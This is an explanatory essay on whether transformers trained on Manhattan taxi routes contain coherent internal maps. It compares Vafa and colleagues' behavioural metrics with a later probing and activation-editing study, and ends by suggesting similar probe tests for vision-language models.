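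The same method could be applied to the number of butterflies in an open vision-language model. After a shift that changes the answer from yes to no, there are several possible outcomes:

| Probe's reading after the shift | Effect of editing the represented number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One butterfly | Changing it to two restores "yes" | The model answered from a false representation of the scene |
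| Two butterflies | Not needed | The right number was available, but the model didn't use it |
| One or two | The answer doesn't change | The probe found information on which the answer doesn't depend |
| No consistent number | No consistent effect | The model may not represent the number at all |

Only the last outcome would give much support to the claim that something is missing, and even then a different probe might succeed. A count of butterflies is also a very small part of a world model. To test whether a network has a coherent world model, researchers need a domain whose true structure they know completely, so that they can compare the network's answers with all of it.

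## The Manhattan taxi model as a test of the argument

A street map is a domain of this kind, because researchers can list every intersection and legal turn. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to give directions to taxis in Manhattan. The models failed to varying degrees when the taxis had to make detours, and the researchers concluded that the models' internal maps were incoherent. In September 2026 another group examined the activations of one of these models and found a largely accurate map.

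### Learning the city from directions

Each training example was a trip, written as a label for the starting intersection, a label for the destination, a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east", and an end marker. The models received no coordinates, street names or pictures. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each intersection has at most one exit in each of eight compass directions.

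Vafa and his co-authors trained separate models on three kinds of route. Two kinds connected the start and end points of real taxi rides from early 2014, one by the shortest route and the other by the shortest route under simulated traffic. In the third, the taxi turned at random at every intersection, and wherever it stopped counted as its destination. This random-walk set was the largest, with 91 million trips, and its model had 1.5 billion parameters.

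All three models did very well by ordinary measures. Their top choice for the next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. On trips between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of their routes were valid, and the shortest-route model found the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

However, legal next turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

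### Compression and distinction

A better test looks at longer continuations. Take a town with six intersections and two-way streets between neighbours:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **South** | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A taxi that starts at 1 reaches 5 whether it goes east and then south or south and then east. If it is heading for 3, a model with the right map should allow the same continuations after either route, including "east, north, end". Vafa and colleagues count a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. If the model allows all of "east, north, end" after the first route but gives "north" only 0.2% after the second, it has treated one place as two, and the pair of routes fails.

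The compression score is the share of such pairs that pass. For each pair, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route and checked whether the model also accepted every turn in them after the other route. A single rejected turn failed the pair, so the score is strict. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of containing a rejected turn, only $0.98^{30}$, or 55%, of pairs would pass.

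The distinction scores test whether a model separates places that differ. For example, the legal turns at 1 are east and south, and both are also legal at 2, so no single turn legal at 1 can rule out 2. But "east, east" is legal from 1 and illegal from 2. Two three-turn continuations, "east, south, east" and "south, east, east", also become illegal from 2 only at their last turn.

Let $B$ be the set of these separating continuations, and $B_m$ the corresponding set for the model, which it allows after a route to 1 but not after a route to 2. In this small example, the two distinction scores are

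$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap B_m|}{|B|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B \cap B_m|}{|B_m|}$$

Suppose the model's set contains "east, east", "south, east, east", "east, west" and "south, north". The first two are among the three real separators, so its recall is 67%. The last two are legal from both places, so its precision is 50%.

Compression corresponds to stability under changes that preserve meaning, and distinction corresponds to sensitivity to changes that alter it. The table gives the results in percent. The figures in the third column come from a linear probe trained to predict the taxi's position from the model's last layer.

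| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position read correctly | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The random-walk model almost always separated different places but failed half the compression pairs, so its main fault was oversensitivity. How bad this fault looks depends on the threshold, which was 1% here. In a smaller run with a threshold of 0.01%, the model's compression score was 79% and its distinction recall was 97%. With a threshold of 0.0001%, compression reached 99% but recall fell to 11%, because almost any continuation then counted as allowed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model's map is incoherent at every threshold. This is true if coherence requires perfect scores, but the model looks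 much better at 0.01% than in the headline result.

Transformers can pass the test. One trained on random games of Othello scored 98% on compression, while one trained on championship games scored zero. Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random players also make the bad moves champions avoid, so the training data covers the full range of possible moves.

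### The reconstructed map and the detours

To visualise the random-walk model's map, the researchers had the model generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of places. A program then traced the routes, drawing the real streets they followed. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the program added a false street, chosen to make as much of the remaining route legal as possible. The resulting map had streets that left an intersection in the wrong direction and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

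A model with a good map might still have produced such a picture by making a few random errors. To check, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same error rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one. But this control leaves out errors that affect later turns, because the rest of the route still follows the true streets after a turn is changed. A model that has lost track of its position may choose later turns for the wrong place too, which would produce a stranger map at the same error rate.

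In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones and checked whether the whole trip was still valid. Each replacement was either a random legal turn or the one the model ranked lowest, and it always left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of valid trips at each replacement rate.

| Training routes | Replacement turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
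|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest | Lowest-ranked | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | Lowest-ranked | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

Changing one turn in a hundred caused the two shortest-route models to fail on about a third or more of their trips. Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to incoherent world models and conclude that the transformers are very far from recovering the true street map.

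Later accounts broadened the finding. According to MIT's article, the detours caused all the navigation models to fail, although the random-walk model still completed 97% of its trips when half its turns were replaced at random. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* extends the conclusion to "even the best-performing large language models". This has some basis, because Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved all the fully specified puzzles but scored 21% on compression. But the puzzles involved three people and three seats, and the language models were from 2024 or earlier.

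### Intersections and streets inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the large random-walk model. They computed a code for each intersection by averaging the model's internal vectors over many visits and subtracting the average for the whole city. On new trips, they identified the taxi's position by finding the code closest to the model's current vector. At layer 18 of 48, this method was correct on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections.

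Vafa's probe had already recovered the taxi's position 99% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these position codes. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required different turns. With the taxi at the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's code from the model's activations and added the code for the second. If the model relies on the code, it should choose the turn that would reach the destination from the second intersection.

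In a trial of 200 such cases, the model did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used codes for random intersections and never when they made no change. In the full test, the edit worked in more than half the cases for 94% of the intersections tested. The codes therefore affect what the model does, which meets Li and colleagues' condition for a causal world model.

To test whether the model also represents the streets connecting intersections, the researchers inserted one intersection's code into a neutral prompt, gave the model a legal turn, and measured which intersection's code grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection ranked first out of 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The researchers also trained probes to predict where each turn would lead, and these were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of the training.

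The researchers' description of the map as "highly faithful" may be reasonable even though one street in ten fails the insertion test, because a failed test doesn't show that the street is missing. In a smaller model, the top-five score on this test fell from 59% to 32% during later training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83% and the model navigated better. The neutral prompt supplies only one previous position, whereas the model normally combines several, so the test may miss streets that the model has learned.

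Besides its position and the streets, the model uses the compass bearing of its goal to reach a destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a pair of internal directions that encode this bearing. When they removed the signal, the model still followed the streets, with more than 99% of its turns legal, but the share of trips that reached a goal 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%.

### How overlapping codes lead to illegal turns

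The model encodes 4,516 intersections in vectors of 1,600 numbers, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among these codes. The codes therefore overlap. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, whereas fully separate codes would be 90 degrees apart. When the model activates the code for one intersection, it also partly activates others.

This does no harm while the signal for the true position is strong. Let $s$ be the strength of that signal, $c$ the overlap between the true code and a wrong one (the cosine of the angle between them), and $r$ the wrong code's share of any other activity, which the researchers treat as noise. The wrong intersection then scores $sc + r$, which exceeds the true intersection's score $s$ when

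$$r > s(1-c)$$

With a signal of 400, the noise must exceed 140 to confuse two intersections whose codes overlap by 0.65, and 360 if they overlap by only 0.1. If the signal weakens to 150, the second threshold drops to 135, so a weak signal makes it possible to confuse places whose codes have little in common.

Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, which limits the effect of mistakes. If the model mistakes one corner for another where the taxi can also go north or east, its next turn will still be legal. It can then recover, because it works out its position partly from the codes for earlier stops. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. They note that Vafa and others criticized such grouping in a 2025 study.

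The protection fails mostly late in a trip, when the goal is still far away. The random pairs used for the reconstructed map were a median of 32 turns apart, compared with nine in the training data. The model had also learned to wander because it was trained on random walks. As a result, 5.4% of positions on the random pairs were at least 60 turns into a trip and still at least 20 turns from the goal, compared with 0.1% of training-like positions. The position signal drops sharply in this region, where 57% of the illegal turns occurred.

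Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what was happening inside the model. The last column shows how much of the probability of an illegal turn disappeared when they removed the noise from the position codes.

| State of the model before the turn | Share of illegal turns | Reduction after removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest code belongs to a wrong intersection and overlaps with the true one | 25% | 80% |
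| True code is strongest, but wrong ones still favour an illegal turn | 24% | 90% |
| Strongest code belongs to a wrong intersection and barely overlaps | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop is active, far from the goal | 16% | 74% |
| Total probability of illegal turns below 0.1%, but the random draw picked one | 6% | – |

Overlap between codes explains the first two rows well. In the third, the position signal is so weak that a nearly unrelated code dominates, which Beckmann and colleagues describe as corruption beyond ordinary interference from overlap. So overlap is a major cause of the illegal turns, but a weak signal and noise can cause them without much overlap.

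### Strengthening the position signal

If the model's map is usable and the model fails only because its estimate of its position is wrong, then supplying the correct position should help. To test this, the researchers added the correct intersection's code to the model's activations after every turn and repeated the tests.

| Test | Original model | With position added |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between random pairs without an illegal turn | 91.5 | 97.3 |
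| Trips completed despite detours | 63.1 | 71.9 |
| Compression | 52.4 | 69.1 |

The 63.1% is for the lowest-ranked replacements at a rate of 75%. Vafa and colleagues reported 51% for the same setting, but their standard error of five points suggests they tested only about 100 trips, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Adding the position prevented about two thirds of the failures on random pairs but only about a quarter of those on detours. Compression also remained far from perfect. Either the added signal wasn't strong enough, or losing track of the taxi's position isn't the model's only problem. The researchers also worked out the position from the real map, so the result shows that the later parts of the model can use a correct position, but not that the model could have supplied one itself.

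The compression results have a different explanation from the one Vafa and colleagues gave. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the model's activations identified the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The errors arose later, during the long continuations, rather than from the model treating one place as two.

To confirm this, the researchers kept pairs of 12-turn routes fixed and moved only the destination. When the destination was one to four turns away, 98% of pairs passed. That fell to 17% when it was more than 60 turns away, although the model still had the right position at the end of both routes almost every time. Moving the destination farther away doesn't make a map worse, so the compression score partly measures how reliably the model completes long trips.

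This matters for other studies that use the score. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) takes higher compression on the taxi data as a sign that the model internally represents routes with the same future more consistently, but the gain could instead come from fewer slips along the way. Teoh and colleagues tried to avoid part of this problem by choosing test trips on which errors were more likely to come from the model's map than from a limit on long-range planning.

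### When brittleness matched the map

Inferring a bad map from brittle behaviour was wrong for the random-walk model but may have been right for the other two. Beckmann and colleagues applied their tests to all three of Vafa's models and to two smaller random-walk models from Teoh and colleagues. The table gives percentages, and its detours use the lowest-ranked replacements at a rate of 75%.

| Model | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Streets identified by probes | Trips completed despite detours |
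|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
| Shortest routes, with traffic | 17.1 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| Random walks, large | 99.6 | 89.2 | 63.1 |
| Random walks, small | 99.7 | 81.9 | 77.5 |
| Random walks, small, trained with NextLat | 99.9 | 94.8 | 78.5 |

The two models that failed on nearly all detours also appeared to have the poorest maps in these tests. A different probe recovered the shortest-route model's position much more accurately, so that model's low score for intersections is partly due to the method. But a model that fails when one turn in a hundred is forced is more likely to lack a map than one that fails only when three quarters are forced. How brittle a model is, and under what changes, is therefore more informative than whether it is brittle at all.

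Among the models with good maps, map quality doesn't predict reliability. A model with a slightly worse map can do better if it keeps track of its position more reliably. The small ordinary random-walk model scored lower on streets than the large one, but its detour completion rate was 14 points higher. On trips between random pairs, it lost its place about a third as often. Teoh and colleagues had trained it on about six times as much text, counting repeats, which may explain its steadier tracking.

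Vafa and colleagues could still defend their conclusion under their own definition, by which a model recovers the world only if it allows exactly the legal sequences of turns after every route. A model that makes illegal turns fails that standard, whatever its activations contain. The standard is reasonable for someone who wants to use the model for navigation. But it misleads readers who take "incoherent world model" to mean that the model contains no accurate map, which is the claim that the last step of the argument from brittleness depends on. Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to the 2026 findings.

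### From taxis to pictures

The taxi case is a working example of a possibility that critics of the argument had mostly defended in principle, but it doesn't show that vision-language models are similar. The random-walk model has no image encoder, so its errors can't involve perception of a picture. More than half of its illegal turns on the random pairs also came deep into a trip, while the goal was still far away, a situation its training data hardly ever contained. Shifting a photograph by two pixels hardly makes it unusual, so if a shift weakens the representation of the butterflies, it must do so in some other way, perhaps through the patch grid.

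Unlike researchers working with photographs, Beckmann and colleagues could also collect examples of every intersection and check the codes against a complete list, because their model's world has a fixed number of places and every turn has one result. They acknowledge that more complex settings may require further abilities. Their study is a recent preprint about one city and a handful of related models. They have released their code, but other groups have had little time to check the results.

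The probing and editing test described earlier for butterflies could start with something equally easy to list, such as the positions of a few coloured blocks on a grid. Researchers could also measure whether the model's internal representation of the correct position weakens when shifting the image changes the answer, as the taxi model's position signal did before many of its illegal turns.
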